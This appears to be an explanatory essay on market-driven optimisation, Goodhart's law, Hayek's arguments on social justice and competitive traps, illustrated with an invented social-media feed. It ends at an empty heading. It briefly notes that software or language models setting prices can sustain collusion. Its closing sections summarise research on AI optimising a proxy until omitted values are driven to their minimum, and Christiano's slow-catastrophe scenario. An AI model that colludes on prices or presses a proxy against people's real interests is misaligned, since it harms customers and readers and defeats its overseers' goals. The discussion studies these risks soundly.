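# Market-driven optimisation, outcomes no one chose, and the delegation of value-laden decisions

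## What it means for an outcome to be chosen by no one

Market-driven optimisation means adjusting a system towards whatever brings its owner revenue or keeps the owner in business against competitors. Online shops adjust prices this way, social media companies the order of posts in a feed, advertising exchanges the matching of advertisements with viewers, and AI developers the answers their language models give. Grocers were already doing this when they moved sweets next to the till, but software has made the practice fast, continuous and hard to follow. Sometimes it produces a result that no person picked, such as a price no manager set or a feed full of quarrels no editor wanted.

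Economists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how to judge outcomes that no one seems to have chosen. Some consider them useful, and say that either way they aren't the kind of thing that can be unjust. Others argue that competition forces them on everyone, or that someone did choose them. A related dispute is whether hospitals, lenders and platforms should hand morally weighty decisions to systems whose workings nobody can follow. Both disputes rest on a few concepts, which are easiest to explain with a small invented case.

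### A feed with three posts

Suppose a company's feed has room for one post at the top of the screen, and there are three candidates. The company's software uses past behaviour to estimate what share of readers will click on each. Suppose also that somebody has asked readers, a day after they saw each post, to rate from 0 to 10 how much they valued seeing it.

| Post | Predicted click rate | Average value on reflection |
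|---|---|---|
| A clinic's notice of new opening hours | 3% | 5 |
| A friend's holiday photographs | 6% | 8 |
| A clip of two strangers shouting in a car park | 11% | 3 |

The company sells advertising and earns more when readers click, so its engineers have written one instruction, which is to sort by predicted click rate, highest first. The clip goes to the top. It draws about 110 clicks per thousand readers, against 60 for the photographs, but a day later readers rate it the lowest of the three. Nobody at the company had selected the clip or watched it.

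The objective is the quantity that people build or train a system to maximise or minimise, here the click rate. Suppose the company wants to offer a feed that readers are glad to have seen. The click rate is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants. Optimisation is the search for the decision that does best on the objective. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, divide any such problem into the objective, the decision variable (what the decision-maker is free to set, here the order of the posts) and the constraints (limits that an acceptable decision must respect). They argue that writing down an objective already requires value judgements, because it means leaving out some goods and weighing the rest against each other.

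Constraints protect less than one might expect. If the company forbids any post with a value rating under 3, the clip still comes first, because the constraint doesn't rank the posts it permits. Laufer and colleagues write that solutions tend to "bump up against" the limit. A minimum rating of 4 would remove the clip, but clicks would still determine the order of the remaining posts.

The company uses clicks instead of asking people what they valued mostly because clicks arrive within seconds and take almost no effort to record, while the ratings take a day and many readers will not answer. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues that people have to construct proxies with limited time and resources, so information about longer-term results drops out. Journal editors, for instance, would like to know whether other scientists will be able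 to replicate a study before they accept it, but they cannot. The same work adds that any proxy in a competitive system becomes a target for the people competing. In the feed, posters who notice what reaches the top will film more quarrels. The availability of data can also largely determine the choice of measure. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of the physicist J.E. Hirsch, who proposed an index of a scientist's contributions that anyone could easily compute from a citation database.

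### Goodhart's law and its limits

This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The three posts show one way it happens. The click rate puts the clinic's notice and the photographs in the right order, and it may be a fair guide across ordinary posts. It fails at the top of the list because sorting puts the post with the highest click rate there, and a very high click rate can come from value or from something else that makes people click.

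Goodhart's law does not always hold, however. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether it holds depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. The measure can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. Optimising harder then amounts to keeping only the cases where M exceeds some threshold, and raising that threshold. What happens to G among the remaining cases depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how often very large values occur.

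If G sometimes takes extreme values and ξ rarely does, a post's very high M usually comes from a very high G, so pursuing the measure keeps finding good posts. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this benign Goodhart. As the tail of ξ grows heavier relative to G's, pursuing the measure first becomes useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) and then harmful to it (the strong form), because the highest scores come from the discrepancy ξ. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a case with no Goodhart effect, in which the measure stays correlated with the goal however high the threshold, and the expected value of the goal rises to its maximum.

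So we cannot infer harm just because a firm optimised a proxy. We also need to know what produces the extreme scores and whether people have started to manufacture them. The posters with their cameras in the car park are doing so, which makes the tail of ξ heavier.

### Four questions inside "no one chose it"

People who say that nobody chose an outcome can mean at least four different things, and arguments about this often go wrong because each side means a different one.

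*Did anyone intend it?* No one intended the shouting in the feed. The company wanted clicks, and the shouting came with them. It would have been just as content with a recipe if that had drawn more clicks. Here, an unchosen outcome is a result that no person or body intended. This definition deliberately leaves the other questions open.

An outcome can be foreseen without being intended. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend the nausea, but expects it and weighs it against the benefit. In the same way, an engineer who has worked on feeds for some years may know that quarrels draw clicks. The phrase "unintended consequences" blurs this distinction by suggesting surprise where there may have been none. Laufer and colleagues draw a similar line for objectives that leave out something important. They imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles and so ends up with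 a factory where conditions are dangerous. The omission was careless if the designer of the calculation did not know about the factory, and deliberate if they did. The mathematics is the same either way, so an investigator needs evidence about the people who built the model to tell which it was.

*Could any single actor have prevented it?* The company's head of product could have, by changing one line of code. For other unchosen outcomes, no one is in that position. Every driver in a rush-hour jam foresees it, but none intends it and none could prevent it by staying at home. The head of product might be closer to the drivers' position if readers were leaving for a livelier rival and the company could not survive losing them. A firm's slack is how far it can depart from the most profitable course before competitors drive it out of the market. Putting the photographs first loses 50 clicks per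 thousand readers, which a company with high profit margins can absorb and one near bankruptcy perhaps cannot.

*Did anyone keep it once they knew?* Suppose the head of product receives the value ratings in March, and clips of this sort still lead the feed in June. The original result was an accident of the sorting rule, but keeping it was a decision, or at least a failure to decide by someone who had the facts. Whether the June feed therefore counts as "chosen" is partly a matter of definition, but that person's knowledge makes a large difference to blame. A company that never collects the ratings because it would rather not know is an awkward case somewhere in between.

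### In what sense a market optimises

The company's software optimises in a plain sense, because people wrote down an objective and a program looks for what scores best on it. People also say that markets optimise, but the meaning is less obvious. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that "maximise profit" is not a usable instruction when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. Firms that realise a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether the survivors reasoned well or were merely lucky.

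He asks the reader to picture thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit their drivers with foresight. Imitation adds to the effect, since firms copy whatever visibly successful firms have in common, and sometimes innovate by accident when they copy imperfectly.

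In another of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every employer truthfully tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs and survive more often, so the industry's average ratio of labour to capital falls even though no employer changed his own. Feeds could change in the same way. If companies rank posts by different rules out of habit, and those that rank by clicks earn more, ranking by clicks will spread even if no one compares the rules.

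Market selection works very differently from optimisation inside a single firm. *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) describes a standard method for tuning advertisements and prices online, the multi-armed bandit. The algorithm tries several options, records the clicks or profits each one brings, and shifts towards what has worked while still testing alternatives. It judges every trial by one measure, which somebody at the firm can change at any time. No one set the market's criterion in that way. A firm in a changing market also can't easily compare one attempt with another, because conditions have shifted in between. Success instead comes through what Alchian calls "a blanketing shotgun process", in which many firms try many things, some of which work.

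The standard of success is also lower than "optimise" suggests. A firm survives if it makes a profit, and it has to beat only its actual rivals, just as a race has a winner even if none of the runners tries hard. Even long survival is weak evidence of skill, because it can result from luck. Alchian illustrates this with a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. The economist Sidney Winter later objected that firms cannot copy a success whose causes nobody understands, and that selection is weak where competition is weak. If he is right, firms in the same market may have more freedom to differ than talk of survival implies.

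*A market is a neural network* (2022), a forum essay, takes the comparison between the two kinds of optimisation much further. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network produces the right output. In the essay, money is the market's training signal: it flows back from consumers through firms to their suppliers, and raises the output of whatever people buy. The author worries that this process will eventually find the goods that people cannot stop wanting, whether or not they are harmful. One commenter objected that networks are powerful because they can handle new inputs, and that he saw no evidence of markets doing so. The author maintained that markets do adjust to new inputs, but granted that a network approximates a fixed hidden function while a market follows changing conditions. The essay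 also leaves open whether satisfying demand maximises any well-defined quantity. This is a serious problem for the analogy, because a market, unlike a firm, may have no objective that could be rewritten if it turned out to be bad.

### Opacity and value-laden decisions

A system is opaque when no one, or no one it affects, can tell why it produced a result. One cause is secrecy. The company may refuse to publish even a short ranking formula, though its engineers understand it and a court could order them to disclose it. Another cause is complexity, which remains after disclosure. Kasy describes a deep neural network as a combination of a very large number of simple functions. Someone who can see every number in the network may still have no idea why it gave the clip 11% and not 7%.

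The causes of an outcome can also be spread across many actors. Suppose feeds across a whole industry become more quarrelsome (whether real ones have is an empirical question). Posters, readers, advertisers and rival companies would all have contributed, but each could explain only their own part, and publishing every company's code would not help much to explain the overall change. Alchian's employers are in the same position. A researcher who collected honest answers from all of them would wrongly conclude that higher wages had changed nothing.

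A decision is value-laden when nobody can make it without ranking some people's interests, or some goods, above others. Kasy argues that AI systems maximise a single measurable objective while people have many divergent ones, so nearly every system produces winners and losers, and judging it requires weighing the gains of some against the losses of others. Choosing the top post is value-laden even if the company gives up clicks and ranks by value, whereas choosing the file format in which a photograph loads fastest hardly is. The clinic's notice averages 5 because the half of readers who use the clinic rate it 10 and the other half rate it 0. The photographs have a higher average, so they take the top spot, and some patients turn up to a locked door. Ranking by the average treats a point of value to one reader as equal to a point to another, which is a disputable moral assumption.

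Deciding which goal to maximise and which to treat as a constraint can matter as much as choosing the values themselves. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to run its transport. It can let private firms maximise profit, subject to a minimum of service for poor neighbourhoods, or it can have a public agency maximise access, subject to a budget. Both approaches consider access and cost, but they may give those neighbourhoods very different bus services. Predictive systems hide similar choices, such as the level of estimated risk at which a lender refuses a loan. Letting a system's output settle such a decision means delegating it. This can happen informally, when the official in charge has the power to overrule the system but never does.

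### The points in dispute

The oldest disagreement is over whether anyone chose the outcome. One can describe the clip's rise as a by-product of sorting, or as the predictable result of a rule that a few identifiable people wrote and profited from. Both descriptions are accurate. People disagree about how much intention, foresight, power to prevent the result, or persistence is needed for it to count as somebody's choice.

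It also matters whether competition left a firm room to choose otherwise. This slack varies from one market to another, and firms have an interest in claiming they have none.

People also disagree about whether an outcome that nobody intended can be unjust. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought it could not, because he believed that only conduct can be just or unjust. One objection is that the patient at the locked door may have a fair complaint about the arrangement, whatever anyone intended by it.

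The remaining dispute is whether an opaque system is worse than the people it replaces. It is also hard to tell how editors, loan officers and judges reach their decisions, and the reasons they give afterwards are not always the real ones.

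## The view that unchosen market outcomes can be useful and are not unjust

Hayek took the idea of an order that nobody planned from eighteenth-century Scotland. The philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations "stumble upon establishments" which result from human action but not from human design. He meant governments and laws as much as trade, and he distrusted the old stories in which one wise lawgiver, such as Lycurgus or Romulus, sets up a whole state. Ferguson was explaining where institutions come from, and he did not say that people should be content with whatever they stumble upon.

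Adam Smith mentions the invisible hand once in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in an argument against restricting imports. He thought that merchants who could earn about the same at home as abroad would keep their capital at home, where they could watch over it and knew whom to trust. In seeking safety and profit, they would support domestic industry and raise the country's output without intending to. Smith claimed only that people who pursue their own interest "frequently" benefit society in this way. Modern readers usually mean a broader claim, which Bowles (2022), in *Frederick Hayek's economy of knowledge*, describes as the surprising idea that competitive markets and private property can harness self-interest for a well-ordered society.

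In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick used the phrase "invisible hand" to name a type of explanation. An invisible-hand explanation shows how a pattern that looks designed could arise without anyone aiming at it. Sometimes a filter produces the pattern, as when Alchian's travellers run out of petrol on every road but one. In other cases people keep adjusting to those around them until nobody has a reason to change. One of Nozick's examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which people who want only a slight majority of their own group nearby end up almost completely segregated. Few people would praise that result, so explaining an outcome this way does not defend it.

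Nozick's defence of markets rests on a separate theory, in which people are entitled to what they acquired fairly or received through voluntary exchange and gifts. A distribution that arises in this way is just, however the holdings are divided. Hayek, by contrast, thinks such a distribution is neither just nor unjust. The difference matters if, for example, somebody stole the land a century ago. Under Nozick's theory, the present pattern of ownership can then be unjust even though no living person chose it.

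### Prices and scattered knowledge

In the 1930s and 1940s, economists argued over whether a planning board could run an economy as well as markets do. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that nobody has all the facts about resources and wants, so most of these economists were wrong to treat the problem as calculating the best solution from known facts. The facts exist in scattered and sometimes contradictory pieces, and many of them are useful only briefly. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle.

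These people cannot simply send what they know to a central office. The office would need statistics, and statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location or quality, even though the decision may depend on those differences. Conditions also change every day. Hayek concludes that the person on the spot has to make the decision. But that person knows very little about the rest of the economy, and needs some way of fitting the decision to what everyone else is doing.

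Prices give producers the information they need to adjust to changes in supply and demand. Suppose that a tin mine closes, or that someone finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers respond by using less tin or switching to another metal, which makes that metal scarcer and raises its price too. The adjustment thus spreads to people who know nothing about the original cause. Hayek stresses that manufacturers don't need to know which of the two events happened, and he compares producers to engineers watching a few dials.

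This is a serious answer to anyone who considers opacity a defect in itself. People normally respond to price changes without knowing their cause. If every buyer of tin had to understand why the price had risen before reacting, the market would lose most of its advantage over the planning board.

But the manufacturer's ignorance is harmless only if the price is a good guide to scarcity. Suppose the mine poisons a river and pays nothing for the damage. Tin is then too cheap, and manufacturers use too much of it because the price doesn't reflect the damage. Or suppose one company buys every mine and doubles the price. Manufacturers will then economise on a metal that is no scarcer than before. In both cases people react to the price exactly as Hayek describes, and their reaction makes the outcome worse.

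The argument is also comparative. Hayek grants that the adjustments are probably never perfect, but he is impressed that thousands of people move in the right direction without an order from anyone. This is a good reason to prefer prices to a planning board, but a much weaker reason to prefer market outcomes without a pollution tax to market outcomes with one, because a taxed manufacturer still responds to prices, and those prices reflect the harm from pollution more accurately.

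### What the first welfare theorem requires

Economists have a more exact account of when markets do well, though Hayek did not rely on it. Under the first welfare theorem, a competitive market in equilibrium allocates goods in a way that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no one could gain without someone else losing. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu separately published modern proofs in 1951.

The proof starts from the market's prices, at which each consumer has bought the best bundle of goods they can afford and each firm has made as much profit as it can. If another allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off, that person's new bundle would have to cost more than her income, since otherwise she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle would have to cost at least their income, provided that a little more money would always let them buy something they'd like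 better. Together, the new bundles would cost more than everyone's combined income. But total income is the value of what people own plus the profits of the firms, and firms are already earning as much as they can at those prices. The economy therefore cannot produce the new bundles, so no such allocation is possible.

Each step depends on a condition that real markets may not meet. One is that buyers and sellers take prices as given. If a company with no rivals can supply a subscription for £2 and charges £10, someone who would pay £6 goes without, although a sale to her at £4 would benefit both of them. The company refuses because it doesn't want to cut the price for everyone else.

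The theorem also requires that there be no externalities, which are effects on other people that nobody pays for. The two strangers in the car park may be humiliated when their quarrel reaches the top of a feed, but neither the poster nor the company pays for that. Buyers must know what they are getting, or the bundle that looks best within their budget may not be the one they would want if they knew. The proof also takes people's wants as fixed, so if using a feed for a year changes what somebody enjoys, the theorem does not show whether the year did them good.

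Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a market outcome is efficient, not that it is fair. An economy in which one family owns nearly everything can be efficient, because any improvement for the others would leave that family worse off. Hayek's reasons for refusing to call market outcomes unfair do not depend on the theorem.

### Justice as a judgement on conduct

Those reasons are in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), which became the second volume of Hayek's *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982). He begins by claiming that, strictly speaking, only human conduct can be just or unjust. We may call a state of affairs just or unjust only if we hold someone responsible for causing or allowing it. A disease is a misfortune, but not an injustice unless someone could and should have prevented it.

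Hayek then argues that each person's income in a market depends on the separate decisions of a great many others, and that no one has the power or the duty to make those decisions add up to a particular result. Rules of conduct could not do so either, because a trader who obeys a rule against fraud still cannot know how her sales will affect the income of every competitor and customer. So there is no one to accuse, and no one has broken a rule. Hayek concludes that "social justice" in a market is a meaningless idea rather than a mistaken one, like "a moral stone". He puts the argument most briefly in *Social Justice, Socialism and Democracy* (1976), the text of a lecture he gave in Sydney, published by the Centre for Independent Studies: "There can be no distributive justice where no one distributes."

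One of his examples is a village where most people can earn a living only by fishing or by cleaning fish. He writes that being born there may be bad luck, but asks who is supposed to have been unjust. He also compares the market to a game of skill and chance. Players can demand that nobody cheats, but they can't sensibly demand that each of them gets the score they deserve.

Hayek concedes that if somebody had deliberately handed out benefits and burdens as the market does, we would often have to call the result very unjust. His defence of market outcomes therefore depends on no one being responsible for them. But he counts allowing something to happen as a form of responsibility, and in another passage he exempts a distribution from the charge of injustice only if it is not the "intended or foreseen" result of somebody's action. People foresee a good deal of what markets do, so his account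 leaves room to call some market outcomes unjust.

### Foreseeable results of rules that we keep

Raymond Plant, a British political philosopher, accepts that nobody intends the distribution that a market produces, but he denies that this settles whether the distribution is unjust. Although no one can predict which shopkeeper will go bankrupt, anyone can predict that people who enter the market with little money and few skills will mostly remain poor. If we foresee this, could change the rules that lead to it, and keep them anyway, then we are responsible for the result. The head of product who keeps the click rule after seeing the readers' ratings is in much the same position, except that she can act alone and voters have to act together.

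In *Hayek's Appreciative Theory and Social Justice*, Cowen (2020) reports a related point from the political philosopher Adam Swift. Swift thinks it obvious that people can be collectively responsible for what their political decisions produce or permit, even when millions of voters share that responsibility.

Hayek does not name Plant in the book, but several passages could serve as replies. In one, he says that nobody foresaw the effects on particular people when market institutions first appeared, and that societies kept these institutions after finding that they improved the prospects of all or most. This is a weak answer to Plant, because in explaining why it was sensible to keep the institutions, Hayek concedes that people kept them with some knowledge of the results.

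His better reply is that an authority would have to control much more than the final payment to guarantee a group a particular share. People learn from wages where others need their work. If wages followed merit or need instead, he argues, someone would have to tell people which jobs to do, and a system of free choice would become one of command. In his view, people who complain about the market can blame us only for tolerating a system in which everyone chooses their own occupation.

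This argument works well against the demand that everyone's income match what they deserve, since no one could meet it without that kind of control. It works much less well against Plant, who needs only a change in the general rules. A different inheritance tax or a better-funded school system alters the prospects of poor children and still leaves everyone free to choose their own job. Hayek himself says that we can't predict or arrange the details of an unplanned order, but that we can predict its general character and influence it by changing the law. The tendency of people who start with little to end with little is part of that general character, so on his account we can influence it too.

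He also argues that because we all receive gains from the market that we did nothing to deserve, we should accept undeserved losses too. That is fair if the gains and losses really do fall on different people over time. Haeffele and Storr, two scholars at George Mason University, write that a thorough critique of social justice has to address rules that predictably favour some groups over others. The comparison with a game doesn't answer the complaint of a player who loses every round because of how somebody wrote the rules.

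### What Hayek allows us to judge

Hayek leaves more room for moral judgement than the phrase "a moral stone" suggests. He thinks that individuals and organisations, including governments, can act unjustly, and he accepts that a rule can be wrong. He approves of the late medieval scholars who held that a competitive price is just only if it comes about without fraud, monopoly or violence. He has no objection to a minimum income outside the market for people who can't earn enough in it, and he allows that helping them may be a clear moral duty. He also says there is a genuine problem of justice in the deliberate design of political institutions, and claims to have no basic quarrel with the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* is about that problem.

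Rawls, though, wanted people to choose between sets of institutions partly by comparing how the worst-off group would fare under each. If that comparison is a question of justice, then foreseeable distributions matter to justice because they affect which rules people should choose. Vallier, a philosopher at Bowling Green State University, argues that Hayek is already committed to something similar, because Hayek wants general rules that predictably raise average welfare or protect everyone from falling below some level. Vallier calls this a kind of social justice under another name.

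Defenders of markets also tend to appeal to results themselves. Tomasi, in *Free Market Fairness*, traces the opposition to distributive justice from David Hume through Hayek to Nozick, and quotes Hume's warning that enforced equality would leave the whole community in want. That warning is a prediction about who ends up poor. If predictable benefits to the poor count in favour of a set of rules, predictable harms to them should presumably count against it.

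A follower of Hayek can answer that the harms matter for reasons of humanity or good policy, but not of justice. *The Mantle of Justice* criticises "justice creep", in which people apply the word to more and more moral judgements. The worry is reasonable, because calling something an injustice usually implies that others may be forced to put it right. But Hayek would already tax people to pay for a minimum income, so the two sides differ less in practice than their dispute over the word suggests. The essay *Raymond Plant, F. A. Hayek and social justice* accepts Plant's case that meeting basic needs is a strict duty, and concludes that this justifies a safety net, though not necessarily a general principle of distribution by need.

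Hayek is therefore right that we cannot infer that anyone has wronged a person just because she has less than someone else. But an unintended outcome can still be open to complaint, because on Hayek's own account we may question the conduct and the rules that led to it. Iris Marion Young goes further and argues that there can be structural injustice even when everyone has acted within accepted rules.

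### Whether the defence covers a platform

Hayek distinguished a cosmos from a taxis. A cosmos is a grown order, such as a language or a market, which nobody made and which serves no single purpose. A taxis is a made order, or organisation, such as an army drawn up for battle, which somebody arranges to achieve an aim. He says that the particular results of a grown order can't be just or unjust, but that distributive justice has meaning inside an organisation. He explicitly counts firms as organisations, along with farms and government departments, all of which exist within the larger grown order of society.

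Hayek wrote nothing about feeds, but his distinction seems to put the invented company's ranking formula among made orders. People wrote it with an aim, and it assigns the scarce places at the top of the screen. Hayek thought that no one could be called unjust for a market outcome, but when the clinic's notice ranks below the car-park clip, the people who wrote the formula could be.

The company cannot defend itself just by saying that its feed is far too complex for anyone to direct. Hayek observes that in the largest organisations the leaders set little more than the general aim and the main tasks, and rules govern the rest, but he still counts these as organisations.

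A stronger reply draws on another passage, where Hayek allows that a spontaneous order might rest entirely on rules that somebody designed. The order is still spontaneous because its outcome depends on countless circumstances the designer couldn't know. The company doesn't know what people will post tomorrow or what they will click on. Posters decide for themselves, and the same formula applies to all of them. On this view, the company is more like a lawmaker than a general, and the order of the posts is like a set of market incomes.

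This argument has some merit, but Hayek expects the rules of a grown order to be independent of any particular purpose, and the company sorts posts by clicks to earn revenue. The company can also move a single post up or down whenever it likes, a power no one has in a market. It sees the results within hours and can rewrite the formula the same day, so it is at least allowing those results. A company that published a fixed formula and never intervened in individual cases would be closer to a lawmaker. Even then, Hayek lets us ask whether a lawmaker's rules are good.

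His argument about knowledge also doesn't apply well to the feed. A price reflects what buyers will give up to have something, while a click takes a reader almost no effort and shows mainly that the post caught her eye. Like the planners' statistics that Hayek criticised, the average click rate lumps together the clinic's patients and everyone else. A formula that estimates clicks for each reader separately would recover some of the lost information, but it would still be estimating clicks. And while the buyer of tin can act sensibly on the price without knowing its cause, a poster whose notice sinks may have no idea what to do differently.

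Hayek's argument fits some pricing systems better than others. An online shop whose software raises the price of heaters when stocks run low is passing on the kind of information he had in mind, and competitors limit how much it can raise the price. If the software instead estimates the most a particular customer will pay, the price depends more on her than on the supply of heaters, and she would be mistaken to conclude from it that heaters are scarce. A ride-hailing company that sets the fare for both drivers and passengers centrally calculates a price that Hayek expected to emerge from many separate bargains. The fare may follow scarcity quite closely, but the company decides how much of it the driver keeps, which is conduct in the ordinary sense.

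Hayek's defence fits best at the level of a whole industry, where many companies compete and no single one determines how quarrelsome feeds become or what heaters cost. These industry-wide outcomes may well be what Hayek calls a grown order, which no one designed, even though each company is a made order. A company that wants to use the same defence for its own formula has to show that competition from its rivals left it unable to choose another.

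## The view that competition pushes systems towards outcomes everyone would reject

Some critics of markets argue that competition leaves no one in an industry, including the owners, any choice, and can lead them all to a result that none of them wants. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, gives the best-known version of this argument. He asks why people keep up arrangements that all of them hate, and answers with the name of Moloch, an ancient god who supposedly demanded child sacrifice. He uses the name as a metaphor to stress that nobody is in charge. The blog post *"Moloch's bargain"?* on Language Log (2025) traces the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" through Alexander's essay to recent research on AI.

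One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from each farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999, because he saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste. The others see this and switch theirs off too. A voluntary pact also fails, because each farmer does best when everyone else signs and he doesn't.

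### A game between two companies

To see how the trap works, suppose the company with the three posts has one rival, and the two share £10 million a year in advertising revenue. Each company's owners would give up £3 million a year to run a feed that readers are glad to have seen. If both companies use the same ranking rule, they split the revenue equally. If only one ranks by clicks, it draws readers away from the other and takes £9 million, leaving its rival with £1 million.

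The table shows the total each company's owners get, which is advertising revenue plus £3 million if they rank by value. The company's result comes before the rival's.

| | Rival ranks by value | Rival ranks by clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Company ranks by value | 8, 8 | 4, 9 |
| Company ranks by clicks | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

If the rival ranks by value, the company gets 8 by doing the same and 9 by switching to clicks. If the rival ranks by clicks, the company gets 4 by continuing to rank by value and 5 by switching. Switching is better in both cases, and the rival's owners can reason the same way. Both companies end up with 5, when they could have had 8. Advertisers still spend £10 million, so the owners have given up the feed they wanted and gained nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

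This outcome arises because a company that switches alone gains £4 million in advertising and loses something its owners value at only £3 million. If readers were slower to change feeds, switching alone might bring in only £2 million. The company that switches would then get 7, and its rival would get 6. Ranking by value would be better whether the rival also ranked by value (8 against 7) or switched (6 against 5), so both companies would keep it. They would have more slack because the rule they prefer would cost them less revenue.

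An enforceable law would also work. Suppose readers leave as quickly as before, but a regulator fines any company £2 million for ranking by clicks. A lone switcher now gets 7 instead of 9, and if both switch, each gets 3. Neither company switches, so neither pays the fine. The owners should welcome this law because it raises their result from 5 to 8. If the regulator fined a company only for switching alone, just one payoff would change for each company, from 9 to 7. Two companies that already ranked by value would keep doing so, but two that ranked by clicks would also carry on, because neither would gain by going back on its own.

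The companies might manage without a law if they expect to compete for many years and can see each other's feeds. Suppose each ranks by value until the other stops, and then ranks by clicks permanently. A company that switches first gains 1 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. Switching is profitable only if its owners treat each year's money as worth less than a quarter of the previous year's. Rivals can keep prices high in the same way, including when software or a language model sets them. Such an arrangement is much harder to sustain among a thousand fish farms, where nobody can punish one cheat without polluting everyone's water.

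The table shows that each company prefers to switch, not that it is forced to. If a feed costs £500,000 a year to run, a company that holds out alone still makes a profit of £500,000. If it costs £2 million, the company loses £1 million a year and eventually closes. Alchian's argument about survival applies only in the second case, where optimising for clicks prevails whatever the owners value. Executives who say that competition forced them to switch could mean that switching was more profitable or that their company would otherwise have closed, and an outsider would need to see the accounts to know which.

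### What the argument needs

Alexander names four things that can keep competition from destroying everything else people care about: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and workers, and coordination, by which he means enforceable agreements. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia, for example, can't let quality fall too far or Americans will stop buying, and it can't cut wages too far or people will refuse to work there. But coffee drinkers lose this protection if the owners find a pesticide that raises yields and secretly makes people ill, and workers lose it if somebody invents a cheaper robot.

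So the argument works only if keeping a value costs a company money and paying customers do not reward it. This may not be true of the feed. If readers get tired of quarrels and leave after six months, ranking by value could bring in more money over a year than ranking by clicks, and a company that measured for long enough would have no reason to switch to clicks. How much changing the ranking costs a platform is an empirical question.

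The argument also depends on competition being fierce. Zvi objects in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that people who despair over Alexander's scenarios in effect assume perfect competition, in which a firm has to make every sacrifice that would strengthen it. Few industries are close to that. For example, a social network whose members stay because their friends are there can make quite a few unprofitable decisions before those members leave.

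Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that this pessimism depends on treating people as entirely selfish, and that people can avoid such outcomes if they are only 95% selfish. That much concern for others would not be enough in the lake example. A farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the others $999 in total. If he gives their losses a twentieth of the weight he gives his own, they count for about $50, so he still switches it off. He would have to give them a weight of about 30% to leave it on. Politics may be more promising than niceness here, because even a completely selfish farmer would be better off voting for compulsory filters and an inspector, provided the inspector cost less than $700 per farm.

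The hardest condition to meet is that everyone would reject the outcome. In the table, both groups of owners lose by switching because they care about the feed. If they cared only about revenue, they would get 5 each whether both ranked by value or both ranked by clicks, so they would have no reason to reject either outcome. The losers would be the readers, and perhaps the two strangers in the car park. A reformer would then have to overcome the owners' indifference, whereas owners who lose by switching would welcome the help.

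### Objectives that leave something out

The game explains why a company might drop a value, but not how much of that value remains when software optimises for something else. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analyse this question mathematically. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources. If the machine keeps improving its score on the objective until it reaches a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

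If the machine stops while an omitted attribute is still above its minimum, it has not finished optimising, because it could reduce that attribute and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

For example, suppose a company has ten units of effort to divide between clicks, x, and its readers' well-being, y, and that the true value of the result to the company is √x + √y. It starts with x = 4 and y = 4, which gives a true value of 4 and leaves two units unused. Software that maximises x uses the spare units first, which raises the true value to about 4.4, so its early results look good. After that, it can raise x only by cutting y. It ends at x = 10 and y = 0, where the true value is about 3.2, lower than at the start.

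The proof assumes that more of each attribute is always better, that each always uses up resources, and that the machine optimises as far as it can. The damage also depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In the example, y cannot fall below zero, so the loss is moderate, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which the loss has no limit. If unhappy readers stopped clicking, x would depend on y, and optimising for x would also tend to protect y.

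This model has no competitors, so a monopolist with the same software would get the same result. But competition gives a company a reason to keep optimising past the point where the true value is highest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by revising the objective along the way, or by having the machine leave unchanged any attributes the objective doesn't mention. Both remedies lower the measured result somewhat, which is easier to accept for a company under less pressure to maximise it.

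In *What failure looks like* (2019), the American AI researcher Paul Christiano applies a similar idea to a whole society. He argues that machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure, and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. Machines might raise people's reported satisfaction without helping them live well, or reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any. The forum post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* notes that the scenario requires machine learning to favour easily measured goals much more strongly than people and institutions already do. Its author doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, partly because better AI might also help people think about goals that are hard to measure and notice when a measure has gone wrong, but does not claim that the objections are decisive.

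### Changes that people cannot undo

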